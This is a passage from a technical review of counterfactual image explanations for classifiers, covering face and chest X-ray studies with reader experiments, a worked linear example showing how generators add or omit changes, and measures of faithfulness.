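The division into shape, texture and background must be chosen correctly before training starts. Sauer and Geiger acknowledge that they assume a known causal structure and that their model needs one main object that stands out from its surroundings. It fails on scenes with several objects and on medical images, which often have no clear foreground.

Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, object to fixing the number and kind of factors in the architecture. They want to handle any set of labelled attributes, and they begin by measuring how strongly two attributes $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ are confounded, which here means that a common cause makes them occur together. Their measure compares what $Z_j$ predicts about $Z_i$ in the data with what would follow from setting $Z_j$ by intervention, written $do(Z_j)$:

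$$I(Z_i\to Z_j)=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(Z_i\,|\,Z_j)}{p(Z_i\,|\,do(Z_j))}\right].$$

If neither attribute causes the other, an intervention on $Z_j$ leaves $Z_i$ unaffected, so $p(Z_i\,|\,do(Z_j))=p(Z_i)$. Summing the measure over both directions then gives $2I(Z_i;Z_j)$, twice the mutual information, which can be estimated from labels alone. If one attribute does cause the other, as age causes grey hair, this formula would count their whole association as confounding.

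Their method, CONIC, reduces the association by altering real images. Suppose nearly every 7 in the training data is red. CONIC collects the few 7s of other colours and trains a CycleGAN, a network that translates between two sets of unpaired images, to turn them into red 7s. The CycleGAN learns to change the colour while keeping the digit, and can then turn a green 9 red. Two pretrained networks check that the colour has changed and the digit hasn't. Unlike a CGN, CONIC starts from a given image, but it needs a label for every attribute it separates.

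Reddy and colleagues compared the two on harder versions of the MNIST data sets, in which the training images always show the digits 0 to 4 as thin and 5 to 9 as thick. They also trained a hair-colour classifier on CelebA and tested it on blond men, who make up about 4% of the men in the data.

| Training images | Colored | Double-colored | Wildlife | CelebA, blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.4% | 43.3% | 28.3% | 70.6% |
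| Original and CGN | 42.2% | 47.5% | 43.8% | 69.3% |
| Original and CONIC | 65.6% | 92.4% | 77.7% | 79.6% |

The CGN made the classifier slightly worse on two of the four data sets, though the CelebA difference is well within the variation between runs. Stroke thickness probably explains much of the CGN's poor performance on the digits. Thickness is part of the mask, so a shape network trained only on thin 3s will draw only thin 3s, and no combination of labels can produce a thick one. Separating the three factors does not remove a spurious cue that lies within one of them, so a classifier test using these images would count reliance on stroke thickness as reliance on shape.

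CONIC's classifier also trains with an additional loss that pulls images of the same class together, so its images alone don't account for its lead. The CelebA test is even weaker evidence, because every face in it is blond and a classifier that always answered "blond" would score 100%. CONIC adds 10,000 generated pictures of blond men to the training data, which could raise the score just by making the classifier answer "blond" more often. The test would also have to include men with dark hair to show that the classifier had stopped using gender.

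## Chest X-rays: do these images help people judge a classifier?

Counterfactual generative networks don't work on chest X-rays, but methods that alter a given image do. Several groups have shown the altered X-rays to radiologists, medical trainees and laypeople. Radiology suits these studies because doctors know what each disease looks like and may notice when an altered image changes something else. X-rays also contain plausible spurious cues. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a classifier could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse.

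### Keeping the anatomy and the devices in place

Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, adapted progressive exaggeration to a classifier that reports 14 findings and was trained on about 198,000 chest X-rays from the public MIMIC-CXR collection. They trained separate explainers for cardiomegaly, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and oedema (fluid in the lungs).

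A generator that works from an encoder's code tends to lose small or unusual details, such as a pacemaker. A doctor may then think that the picture shows a different patient, or that the classifier relies on the pacemaker. To prevent this, Singla and colleagues changed the reconstruction loss between an X-ray $x$ and its redrawn version $x'$:

$$L_{rec}(x,x')=\sum_j\frac{\|S_j(x)\odot(x-x')\|_1}{\sum S_j(x)}+D_{KL}\big(O(x)\,\|\,O(x')\big).$$

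A segmentation network produces the masks $S_j$ for the heart, the lungs and the background. Dividing each region's error by the region's size gives the heart as much weight as the much larger background. The second term uses an object detector. $O(x)$ lists the probability of a device at each place where the detector found one in the original image, and $O(x')$ lists the probabilities at the same places in the redrawn image.

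With this loss, the detector still found the pacemaker in 52% of counterfactuals, up from 40% with a plain pixel loss, and other hardware in 63%, up from 32%. The detector is only 80% accurate, so it may have missed some devices. But the loss applies only when the generator redraws the original, so a counterfactual can lack the pacemaker as long as the generator can put it back afterwards.

Singla and colleagues checked whether a pacemaker's disappearance from a counterfactual image reflects how the classifier makes its decision. They took X-rays of 300 patients with pacemakers whom the classifier had labelled as having cardiomegaly, painted over the device to match its surroundings, and ran the classifier again. Its output changed by only 0.03 on average. In these images, then, the pacemaker's disappearance is an extra change made by the generator. The test is one-sided because an enlarged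 heart could keep the score high by itself. Adding pacemakers to X-rays of normal hearts would show whether the device can raise a low score.

### Measuring hearts and lung corners

Radiologists diagnose cardiomegaly with the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the chest. A ratio above 0.5 indicates an enlarged heart. Pleural effusion blunts the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the chest wall. Singla and colleagues trained a detector to score how healthy that corner looks. They applied both measures to real X-rays that the classifier scored below 0.2 or above 0.8, and to the counterfactuals made from those X-rays.

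| Images | Cardiothoracic ratio (cardiomegaly) | Healthy-corner score (effusion) |
|---|---|---|
| Real, classified negative | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Negative images made positive | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Real, classified positive | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Positive images made negative | 0.42 | 0.61 |

All four changes go in the medically expected direction, each with $p<0.0001$, and Singla and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses clinically relevant features. The sizes of the changes make this conclusion less certain. When the explainer moved negative images to the top of the classifier's range, the average heart-size ratio reached only 0.50, the clinical borderline, compared with 0.56 in real positive images. For individual patients, the ratio rose by an average of 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.07. If these differences are roughly normal, the ratio did not rise in about a third of the images,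 though errors in the automatic outlines account for some of the spread. Either the classifier is very sensitive to small differences in heart size, or something else in the picture also raised its score. Like the earlier heart-size test, this one does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Twelve residents and six X-rays

Singla and colleagues then asked 12 radiology residents to look at explanations for cardiomegaly. Each resident saw six X-rays, two that the classifier scored as positive, two as borderline and two as negative. The residents made their own diagnosis, saw the classifier's answer without an explanation, and then saw three explanations in random order: a heat map of important regions, a loop of two images from a CycleGAN, and a video from the new explainer. The CycleGAN had been trained to translate between X-rays with very high and very low classifier scores, but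 its training didn't use the classifier's scores for the images it generated.

The residents rated their agreement with the statement that they understood how the system had reached its assessment, and finally chose the explanation they found most helpful.

| Explanation | Understanding (1 to 5) | Chosen as most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.14 | 5% |
| Heat map | 3.31 | 18% |
| CycleGAN | 3.24 | 16% |
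| Counterfactual video | 3.72 | 57% |

(The paper's text gives 57% for the last figure and its table gives 0.24. The table is probably wrong, because 0.24 is the average of all four shares.)

The residents clearly preferred the video. Their ratings of understanding are less decisive, because the only significant difference was between the video and no explanation ($p=0.018$), not between the video and the heat map. The analysis also treats 72 ratings from 12 people as independent, and the condition without an explanation always came first.

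The CycleGAN's images scored higher than the new explainer's for looking like a chest X-ray (4.55 against 4.24) and like the same patient (4.51 against 4.14). But only 43% of the CycleGAN's images changed the classifier's score enough to count as valid, compared with 91% of the new explainer's. Some residents complained that nothing changed in the CycleGAN's loop.

The residents' written comments help explain what they meant by "understanding." Without an explanation, 23 responses expressed understanding, either because the residents agreed with the classifier's answer or because they assumed that it compared the heart with the chest, as they would. A video of a growing heart would strengthen that assumption whether or not it was true.

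In 17 responses, residents noticed changes in the video unrelated to heart size, such as in image density. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned a shortcut. However, residents also noticed such changes in the CycleGAN's images in 17 responses, so the changes could come from differences between the two groups of X-rays that don't affect the classifier's output.

### Latent Shift: can radiologists spot a wrong prediction?

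The residents did not have to tell the classifier's correct answers from its mistakes. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, tested this with a much simpler generator. They trained a plain autoencoder to reproduce X-rays, with no discriminator and no prior on its codes. To explain a classifier $f$, they encode the X-ray as $z$, compute one gradient through the decoder $D$, and move the code along it:

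$$z_\lambda=z+\lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z},\qquad x_\lambda=D(z_\lambda).$$

The xGEMs search computes a new gradient after every step, while Latent Shift computes the gradient once and moves along it in a straight line. Negative values of $\lambda$ remove the evidence for a finding, and positive values exaggerate it. Decoding at a range of $\lambda$ values gives the frames of a short video.

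Cohen and colleagues settled on a code of 4,608 numbers. The changes were spotty and did not clearly alter the disease when the code was very large, and the decoder's images lost the ribs when it was very small.

Because the autoencoder is independent of the classifier, one autoencoder can explain several classifiers. For cardiomegaly, the explanations for one classifier concentrated on the right side of the heart, while those for another covered both sides. Both sets of explanations used the same decoder, so the difference must come from the classifiers. Cohen and colleagues also replaced a classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer. The heat maps from Latent Shift changed faster than those from three gradient methods, which is good evidence that the Latent Shift maps depend on what the classifier has learned.

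In the reader study, two radiologists with 2 and 12 years of experience judged 240 predictions covering six findings. Half the predictions were false positives. The radiologists saw each X-ray twice, once with three gradient heat maps and once with the Latent Shift video and its heat map. They rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5. A useful explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones.

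With the video, confidence in correct predictions rose by 0.15 ($p=0.01$). Confidence in wrong predictions also rose, by 0.04 ($p=0.57$). The video therefore widened the gap between right and wrong predictions by only 0.11 points on a five-point scale. The changes in individual ratings had standard deviations of 0.95 and 1.06, and each group had 240 ratings. Treating the ratings as independent, the gap divided by its standard error is

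$$\frac{0.15-0.04}{\sqrt{0.95^2/240+1.06^2/240}}\approx\frac{0.11}{0.092}\approx1.2,$$

where a value of about 2 would be significant. The first result is significant and the second is not, but this does not show that the video helps radiologists separate the two kinds of prediction. Cohen and colleagues say themselves that false positives were hard to detect and that the results raise concerns about overconfidence. They add that some of the labels may have been wrong, in which case a few of the "false" positives were correct.

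*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) reports the same study's results by finding. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 when the prediction was right and fell by 0.15 when it was wrong. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it rose by 0.23 and fell by 0.03. These are the two best results out of six, and each figure is based on only 40 ratings, so chance may explain much of the improvement.

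The same paper also describes how the video can expose a mistake. The classifier sometimes confused a port, a small device implanted under the skin for giving drugs, with a mass. As the prediction for a mass fell, the port in the video shrank, so a radiologist could see that the classifier had mistaken the port for a mass. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, one of the two readers was sure that the classifier sometimes responded to a chest tube. Nobody tested this, but painting over the tube, as Singla and colleagues did with pacemakers, would test it directly.

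### GANterfactual: laypeople predict the classifier's answer

Can people without medical training learn from such images how a classifier works? Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, studied this with a CycleGAN that does receive feedback from the classifier. One generator, $G$, turns normal X-rays into ones with pneumonia, and another, $F$, does the reverse. Mertes and colleagues added a loss on the classifier's two probabilities $C$, the first for "normal" and the second for "pneumonia":

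$$L_{counter}=\mathbb E_x\big\|C(G(x))-(0,1)\big\|^2+\mathbb E_y\big\|C(F(y))-(1,0)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $x$ is a normal X-ray and $y$ is one with pneumonia. The loss raised the flip rate to 94.7%, from 37.8% for an ordinary CycleGAN. The classifier, an AlexNet, was 91.7% accurate. Mertes and colleagues did not try to improve its accuracy, because they wanted to explain its mistakes as well.

The researchers collected answers from 122 people online and analysed those of 118, eight of whom had experience in health care. One of three groups saw the counterfactuals. The other two saw heat maps, one from LIME, which highlights patches of the image, and the other from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the classifier's answer back to single pixels. Each participant saw 12 X-rays, six of which the classifier had got wrong. For each X-ray, participants moved a slider to fade from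 the original to the explanation, predicted the classifier's answer, and then saw the actual answer it gave.

The table gives the advantage of the counterfactuals as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Outcome | Against LRP | Against LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's answer | 1.47 | 1.55 |
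| Describing what the classifier looks for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the classifier | 0.58 | not significant |

The advantage in prediction is very large, but the counterfactual can reveal the classifier's answer. If the lungs become cloudier as the slider moves, the classifier must have classified the original as normal, and if they clear, as pneumonia. The heat maps contain no such clue, partly because Mertes and colleagues left out the regions that counted against the answer. An unfaithful generator would help just as much if someone used the classifier's answer to choose between $G$ and $F$. In a better test, participants would practise with an explanation, then predict the classifier's answers for new X-rays without one.

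A different problem with the scores for describing the classifier is that they were based on what the labels mean. Participants got full marks for mentioning cloudy lungs because lung opacity defines the pneumonia class in the data, but the classifier may have learned something else as well. Some participants with heat maps thought it used the abdomen, the spine or the armpits. They got no credit, although they could have been right.

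The trust ratings are the hardest result to interpret. The LIME group trusted the classifier about as much as the counterfactual group did, despite being far worse at predicting its answers, and Mertes and colleagues warn that the LIME group's trust may be unjustified. The feedback also didn't include the correct diagnosis, so participants could not learn that the classifier was wrong on half of the X-rays they saw. Their ratings could therefore reflect how convincing the explanations were, but not how often the classifier was right.

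### StylEx before panels of specialists

In *CheXplaining in Style*, which adapts StylEx to chest X-rays, radiologists judged the pictures themselves. The method replaces AttFind's search over single style coordinates with a search over the eight main directions in which the coordinates vary together. This cut the search from 12 hours to 5 minutes and still flipped the label of 91% to 95% of the images, depending on the disease. However, each direction moves many style coordinates at once, which can bring back the entanglement that StylEx was meant to reduce.

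The radiologists first listed the signs of cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and atelectasis, then looked for them in ten healthy X-rays that the generator had altered along the three most influential directions for each disease. Most of the main signs appeared, and every direction produced at least two of the listed signs. This confirms that the generator draws recognisable signs of disease, but a viewer can't tell which of the signs in an image changed the classifier's answer.

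One of the counterfactuals for cardiomegaly gained a pacemaker. *CheXplaining in Style* takes this as evidence that the classifier learned to associate pacemakers with heart disease. That may be true, but Singla and colleagues tested a different classifier and found that its output hardly changed when a pacemaker appeared or disappeared in the images. The image alone therefore does not show whether a classifier relies on pacemakers.

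In a 2023 study, Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to eight tasks on chest X-rays and two kinds of eye photograph. For each attribute it found, a clinical specialist suggested what was changing in the images, and a panel that also included engineers and social scientists discussed why the attribute might be useful to the classifier. Some attributes were familiar clinical signs, such as an enlarged heart. Others had more to do with how the pictures were taken or with patients' lives. For example, underexposed X-rays were associated with predictions of "abnormal", and eye make-up with predictions of low haemoglobin.

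Lang and colleagues treat the panel's interpretations as hypotheses for further study and state that the method was not designed to infer causality. The underexposure hypothesis is easy to test, because ordinary image processing can change the exposure of a real X-ray without a generator. Running the classifier on the original and the altered X-ray would show whether it responds to exposure. The same approach would help test the density changes the residents noticed.

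### How a generator invents or removes disease

An extra change to a face might add lipstick. In an X-ray it can add a second disease. Cardiomegaly and pleural effusion often occur together, so suppose that 30% of the X-rays that a classifier calls cardiomegaly also show an effusion, compared with 10% of the rest. The generator can satisfy the discriminator only if 30% of its cardiomegaly images show an effusion too. With $q_0$ for the share among the original images and $q_1$ for the share among those it imitates, the generator has to add the finding to at least

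$$q_1-q_0=0.30-0.10=20\%$$

of the images, even if the classifier ignores effusions. In the other direction, it has to remove real effusions from some of the pictures. Cohen, Luck and Honari warned in 2018 that losses of this kind can hallucinate features in medical images. Anyone checking the classifier would be misled about what it uses. A doctor who took the picture as information about the patient could make a more serious mistake.

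A plain autoencoder can also erase signs of disease, even though it is trained without a discriminator. Cohen and colleagues ran their classifiers on X-rays and on the autoencoder's reconstructions of them, with the latent code unchanged. The predicted probability fell by an average of 0.12 for X-rays with a positive label and 0.04 for those with a negative label. One classifier's average for effusion dropped from 0.54 to 0.32. The autoencoder evidently removes some features the classifiers respond to, and a video made from its output cannot show those features disappearing because they are missing from every frame.

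When a generator is trained with a classifier, the classifier may give the intended label to generated images more often than it labels real ones correctly. In *medXGAN*, Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues (2022) gave their generator one code for the patient's anatomy and another for the disease, and set the disease code to zero for a healthy image. Their COVID-19 classifier labelled 75.0% of real X-rays correctly, but it gave the intended label to 93.7% of generated ones. The generated images are therefore well suited to showing what the classifier identifies as COVID-19. But they may include features that the classifier wrongly associates with the disease, so they are poor material for teaching people what COVID-19 looks like.

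Doctors and students may also find disease harder to recognise in generated X-rays. Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, showed X-rays to 26 medical students and 16 doctors. A VAE combined with a causal model had altered some of the images to show a healthy chest, pneumonia or pleural effusion. Participants were less accurate and less confident when diagnosing the generated images than the real ones (both $p<0.001$). The study did not involve explaining a classifier, but the same difficulty would affect such explanations, because a reader who misjudges what a counterfactual shows will also misjudge what it implies about the classifier.

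Newer generators produce more convincing images. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) adapts large pretrained image models to X-rays and uses the resulting counterfactuals to detect and reduce a medical classifier's reliance on shortcuts. For retinal images, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* proposes showing people with diabetes how their eyes might look after good or poor blood sugar control. This would be a forecast, but a generator guided by a classifier of existing disease has not learned how one person's eye changes over time. Specialists could hardly tell these retinal images from real ones, so they would have little chance of noticing a false lesion added by the generator.

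## A worked comparison on classifiers whose rules are known

Nobody can write down the rule that a face or X-ray classifier has learned, so it is hard to check whether a counterfactual image shows that rule. Classifiers with very simple rules avoid this problem. The example here is invented for illustration and reduces each face to two attributes: $s$, how broadly the person smiles, and $g$, how female the face looks. Both follow a standard normal distribution across the data, so one unit is one standard deviation, and their correlation is 0.8. Classifier A scores only the smile, while classifier B gives both attributes equal weight:

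$$\text{A: } s,\qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.5s+0.5g .$$

The task is to raise a face's score by 2, and each counterfactual image is written as a pair (change in smile, change in gender). A faithful image for classifier A is (2, 0). For classifier B, the smallest change that works is (2, 2), which shows both cues.

The closest published parallel is *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022), which checked its explanation scores against the known behaviour of a linear classifier of face attributes. It assumed that the attributes are independent, which removes the main difficulty.

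### Latent search gives two rules nearly the same picture

Take the earlier linear decoder, $a=Mz$ with a standard normal code $z$, and suppose that it has learned the covariance of the data perfectly:

$$MM^{\top}=\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The search looks for the shortest change $\Delta z$ that raises the score $w^{\top}a$ by 2. Any part of $\Delta z$ at right angles to $M^{\top}w$ adds length without affecting the score, so the shortest change is a multiple of $M^{\top}w$. The condition $w^{\top}M\Delta z=2$ determines which multiple:

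$$\Delta z=\frac{2}{w^{\top}\Sigma w}\,M^{\top}w,\qquad \Delta a=M\Delta z=\frac{2\,\Sigma w}{w^{\top}\Sigma w}.$$

The picture therefore changes along the covariance matrix times the classifier's weights, the same direction as a gradient step in the earlier linear model.

For A, $w=(1,0)$, which gives $\Sigma w=(1,0.8)$ and $w^{\top}\Sigma w=1$, so the picture changes by (2, 1.6). For B, $\Sigma w=(0.9,0.9)$ and $w^{\top}\Sigma w=0.9$, so it changes by (2, 2). Both pictures show a much broader smile on a much more female face. They differ only by 0.4 standard deviations of gender, which a viewer could easily miss, even though A ignores gender.

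The extra change appears because it makes the code move shorter. One decoder with the right covariance is $s=z_1$ and $g=0.8z_1+0.6z_2$. Moving $z_1$ by 2 produces (2, 1.6). To produce the faithful (2, 0), the search would also have to move $z_2$ by −2.67 to cancel the gender change, and the whole move would be 3.33 long instead of 2. For a correlation $\rho$, changing the smile alone by 2 takes a move of length

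$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},$$

which is 4.6 at a correlation of 0.9 and 14 at 0.99. Reddy and colleagues observe that generating counterfactuals becomes harder as confounding increases, and in the linear case this formula shows how much harder.

Two more rules show how misleading the pictures can be.

| Classifier's score | Change in smile | Change in gender |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ (classifier A) | 2 | 1.6 |
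| $0.5s+0.5g$ (classifier B) | 2 | 2 |
| $g$ | 1.6 | 2 |
| $s-0.8g$ (classifier C) | 2 | 0 |

The counterfactual for a classifier that uses only gender still shows a broad smile. The problem is more serious for classifier C, which subtracts 0.8 times gender from the smile, as a developer might do to make the scores uncorrelated with gender. Its counterfactual leaves gender unchanged, as a faithful counterfactual for A would. Someone who compared the pictures for A and C would conclude that C ignores gender and A uses it, when the opposite is true.

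In principle, anyone who knows $\Sigma$ can undo the distortion, because $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta a$. Multiplying (2, 1.6) by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives (2, 0), the correct proportions for A. But the inverse magnifies errors. If an attribute classifier measured the gender change as 1.8 instead of 1.6, the calculation would give gender more than a third of the smile's weight.

### The same formula in brain imaging

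The covariance formula comes from a different field. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, proved it for linear classifiers of brain recordings. They ask how strongly each measurement in $x$ varies with the classifier's output $y=w^{\top}x$. The best fit of the form $x\approx py$ minimises $\mathbb E\|x-py\|^2$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

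$$p=\frac{\mathbb E[xy]}{\mathbb E[y^2]}=\frac{\Sigma w}{w^{\top}\Sigma w}.$$

They call $p$ the activation pattern. The picture from the latent search is this pattern multiplied by 2.

Haufe and colleagues wanted to learn about the brain, not the classifier. In one of their examples, two experimental conditions differ in channel 1 of a recording but not in channel 2. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1 because it uses channel 2 to cancel noise. A surgeon who read the weights as a map of brain function might cut in the wrong place. The activation pattern is correct for the surgeon's purpose because it is zero for channel 2, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what the classifier relies on, since it leaves out the input with the largest weight. Classifier C's picture omits gender for the same reason.

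Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study the same kind of noise-cancelling feature but treat its appearance in an explanation as a fault. By their definition, a feature can be important only if it is statistically related to the label. They show that when the search changes the features directly, the nearest counterfactual also changes the noise-cancelling feature, and they warn that people may wrongly conclude that this feature influences the classifier's decision. But the feature does influence the decision, because its weight is not zero, so the counterfactual is a faithful explanation of the classifier. The mistake would be to conclude that the feature is related to the label.

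### Labelled attributes remove the covariance, unless the decoder leaks

In attribute-informed perturbation, the search changes the attributes themselves, and the penalty that Yang and colleagues use makes a unit of change in any single attribute equally costly. If the rest of the code stays fixed and the decoder is perfect, the shortest change is

$$\Delta a=\frac{2w}{w^{\top}w},$$

without $\Sigma$. This gives (2, 0) for A, (2, 2) for B and about (1.22, −0.98) for C. The pictures now differ clearly, however strongly smiles and gender correlate in the data.

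A real decoder, though, learns from faces whose attributes are correlated, so it may not be able to change one attribute without changing the other. Suppose that raising the smile input by one unit also makes the face more female by $k$ units. A's picture then changes by $(2,2k)$. With $k=0.3$, the gender change is 0.6, and with $k=0.8$, the picture is the same as the one from the latent search. The attribute vector is still $(2,0)$ in both cases, because the search did not change the gender input.

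A leak from the gender input into the smile causes a different error. A's score then responds to the gender input, and the shortest change uses both inputs:

$$\frac{2}{1+k^2}\,(1,k).$$

With $k=0.3$, the gender entry rises by 0.55, which looks like a gender bias in a classifier that has none.

### A generator trained to match real faces

Progressive exaggeration trains its generator to match real faces that have the requested score. In the invented data, faces that score 2 higher on A are 1.6 units more female on average. A generator trained only to match those faces therefore shifts gender by 1.6 units on average, as the latent search does.

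Real faces show the same effect on a smaller scale. Luedtke and Fukumizu (2025), in *DoubleGen*, report that 65% of smiling faces in CelebA are labelled female, compared with 52% of the others. For lipstick, the figures are 56% and 38%. They trained an ordinary diffusion model on smiling faces alone and point out that such models overrepresent these attributes if the aim is to show how the same celebrities would look if everyone smiled. The DoubleGen training method corrects for recorded differences between people who smile and people who don't.

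The percentages correspond to correlations with smiling of about 0.13 for gender and 0.18 for lipstick, far below 0.8. These are correlations between yes-or-no labels, and the underlying attributes may be more closely related. Even so, a generator trained on ordinary CelebA faces should change each of the other attributes fairly little, though it may change many at once. The invented example is closer to the experiments in which researchers removed all the smiling women or all the smiling men from the training data.

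A reconstruction loss pulls the extra change back towards zero. Let $h$ be the change in gender for A, and let squared penalties stand in for the actual losses, one for differing from the real average and one, with weight $\lambda$, for altering the query:

$$\min_h\;(h-1.6)^2+\lambda h^2\quad\Rightarrow\quad h=\frac{1.6}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$ the gender change falls to 0.8, and with $\lambda=9$ to 0.16. For B, the same kind of penalty on both attributes leaves the change at (2, 2), because no smaller change raises the score by 2. A stronger penalty therefore makes A and B easier to tell apart, though the discriminator counteracts the penalty. The actual losses in progressive exaggeration are more complicated than these squared terms.

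### Moving one attribute at a time

StylEx changes one coordinate at a time, so a correlation between coordinates in the data doesn't matter. Suppose one coordinate controls only the smile and another only gender. A unit step in the smile coordinate changes A's score by 1 and B's by 0.5, and a unit step in the gender coordinate changes A's score by 0 and B's by 0.5, so the two rules are easy to distinguish.

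Entanglement makes A and B harder to distinguish. If each coordinate also moves the other attribute by $e$, the smile and gender coordinates change A's score by 1 and $e$, respectively, and each changes B's score by $0.5(1+e)$. At $e=0.3$, A's effects are 1 and 0.3, while B's are both 0.65. At $e=1$, both coordinates move the two attributes equally and every effect is 1, so A and B look identical.

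Even with clean coordinates, a single picture can leave out part of B's rule. If only one coordinate changes, raising B's score by 2 requires a change of (4, 0) or (0, 4). Each change produces a valid picture, but a viewer needs both pictures to see that B uses two cues.

A counterfactual generative network varies its factors independently. It has no separate controls for smiles and gender, but the same principle applies to them. In the invented data, faces that are one unit more female score 0.8 higher on A, because they also smile more, and 0.9 higher on B. When smile and gender vary independently, one unit of gender adds 0 to A's score and 0.5 to B's, which are their true weights on gender.

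Varying the attributes independently also produces unusual faces. One example is a face with a smile value one standard deviation above average and a gender value one below. If the attributes were independent, 37% of faces would be at least as unusual, measured by probability density. In the correlated data, only 0.7% are. A linear classifier applies the same rule to rare faces as to common ones, but a neural network may not.

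### A cue that the decoder cannot draw

Now suppose that a classifier scores $0.5s+0.5t$, where $t$ is the strength of a small tag in the corner of the photograph, and that the decoder cannot draw tags. Since $t$ can't change, the smile has to provide the whole increase:

$$0.5\,\Delta s=2\quad\Rightarrow\quad\Delta s=4 .$$

The smile in the picture is four standard deviations broader, and there is no tag. A latent search also makes the face 3.2 units more female. If the decoder could draw tags, and tags varied independently of the face with variance 1, the latent search would change the smile by 2, gender by 1.6 and the tag by 2.

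A classifier that scores $0.5s$ and ignores tags gets exactly the same picture, so the large smile doesn't reliably indicate that something is missing, and no counterfactual from this decoder can distinguish the two classifiers. Pasting a tag onto a real photograph would distinguish them, because it raises the score of only the classifier that uses tags.

A counterfactual can also omit a change that the generator is able to draw. Bender and colleagues (2025) trained a network on images of a square against a plain background. The label depended on the square's brightness, but the background's brightness correlated with it and the background covered more pixels, so the network learned to use the background. DiME, a counterfactual method based on diffusion models, flipped the network's prediction on 32% of the images, yet its score for changing the background was zero. Bender and colleagues'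 own method used the same diffusion model, flipped the prediction on every image and changed the background. They attribute the other methods' failures to searches that get stuck where the classifier's output is flat or at a local optimum.

### What carries over to real networks

Haufe and colleagues expect an exact formula like theirs to exist for nonlinear models only in very special cases. A local version does hold for a single small step. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, show that a step of size $\eta$ up the gradient in latent space changes the image by approximately

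$$\Delta x\approx\eta\,JJ^{\top}\,\nabla_x f ,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the decoder's image with respect to the code. For the linear decoder, $JJ^{\top}$ is $\Sigma$. The split between what the decoder contributes and what the classifier contributes therefore survives, and so do both extra change and missing change.

Dombrowski and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, $JJ^{\top}$ suppresses directions that lead away from realistic images. This helps against adversarial noise but not against extra changes that keep the image realistic, such as making a face more female. For autoencoders and GANs, the proof assumes that the generator covers all of the data. A decoder that cannot generate tags does not meet this assumption.

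The exact sizes of the changes do not carry over, because $JJ^{\top}$ describes the decoder around one face, while $\Sigma$ describes the whole data set. Suppose the correlation arises because the data contain smiling women and unsmiling men, with no correlation inside either group. Small steps might then change only the smile, and gender might change later, when the search crosses from one group to the other.

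The result can also depend on which decoder training produces. In the linear example, every decoder with covariance $\Sigma$ gives the same picture. But two nonlinear decoders can generate the same distribution of faces and give different counterfactuals. For instance, rotating each code around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin leaves the codes' normal distribution unchanged but changes $J$. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) points out that straight-line distances in latent space ignore the geometry of the data, so a search that uses them may leave the region of realistic images. It proposes distances derived from the decoder instead.

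Rare combinations of attributes can be harder to obtain than the linear example suggests. In that example, broadening a smile without changing gender takes a longer move but is always possible. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women's faces from CelebA, their diffusion system C-VCE succeeded in 1.3% of cases, compared with 75% for an earlier method. They explain that C-VCE has learned which attributes occur together and suppresses edits that contradict those patterns, a clear case of what Parafita and Vitrià call causal blindness.

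An average effect of zero is also weaker evidence that a classifier ignores an attribute when the classifier is nonlinear. If the score is $s\times g$ and the two attributes vary independently, the average score is zero at every value of $g$, although changing $g$ by one unit changes each face's score by $s$. A test has to vary gender at several fixed levels of smiling to detect this.

Comparisons between classifiers are more reliable, but only for detecting differences. With the same face, decoder and deterministic search, different pictures show that two classifiers differ, but classifiers that differ can also produce similar pictures, as A and B do. Reversing one change in the finished picture gives more information. Restoring the original gender while keeping the new smile leaves A's score 2 above the original but lowers B's from 2 above to 1 above. The same test works on a real network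 if an image editor can change gender without changing the smile, but its result applies only to the face tested.

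## How faithfulness is measured, and how the methods score

Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly when nobody knows the rule a trained network follows. Bender and colleagues (2026) require that a faithful counterfactual is realistic, that realistic images close to it also get the new label, and that the change follows the direction the classifier responds to most strongly. Nobody can check these conditions directly because the set of realistic images is unknown, so they score methods on substitute measures. They leave out FID and distance from the query. An edit that spreads many small changes over a picture can score well on distance without helping the user understand the classifier's decision.

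### Planted cues

A researcher who plants a cue in the training data knows at least one thing the classifier may have learned. In a 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues used three data sets of this kind. In one, a copyright tag in the corner of CelebA portraits correlates with smiling. In Square, the set of squares on plain backgrounds described earlier, the background's brightness is the spurious cue. The third is a subset of Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, in which every malignant sample comes from one hospital and every benign sample comes from another.

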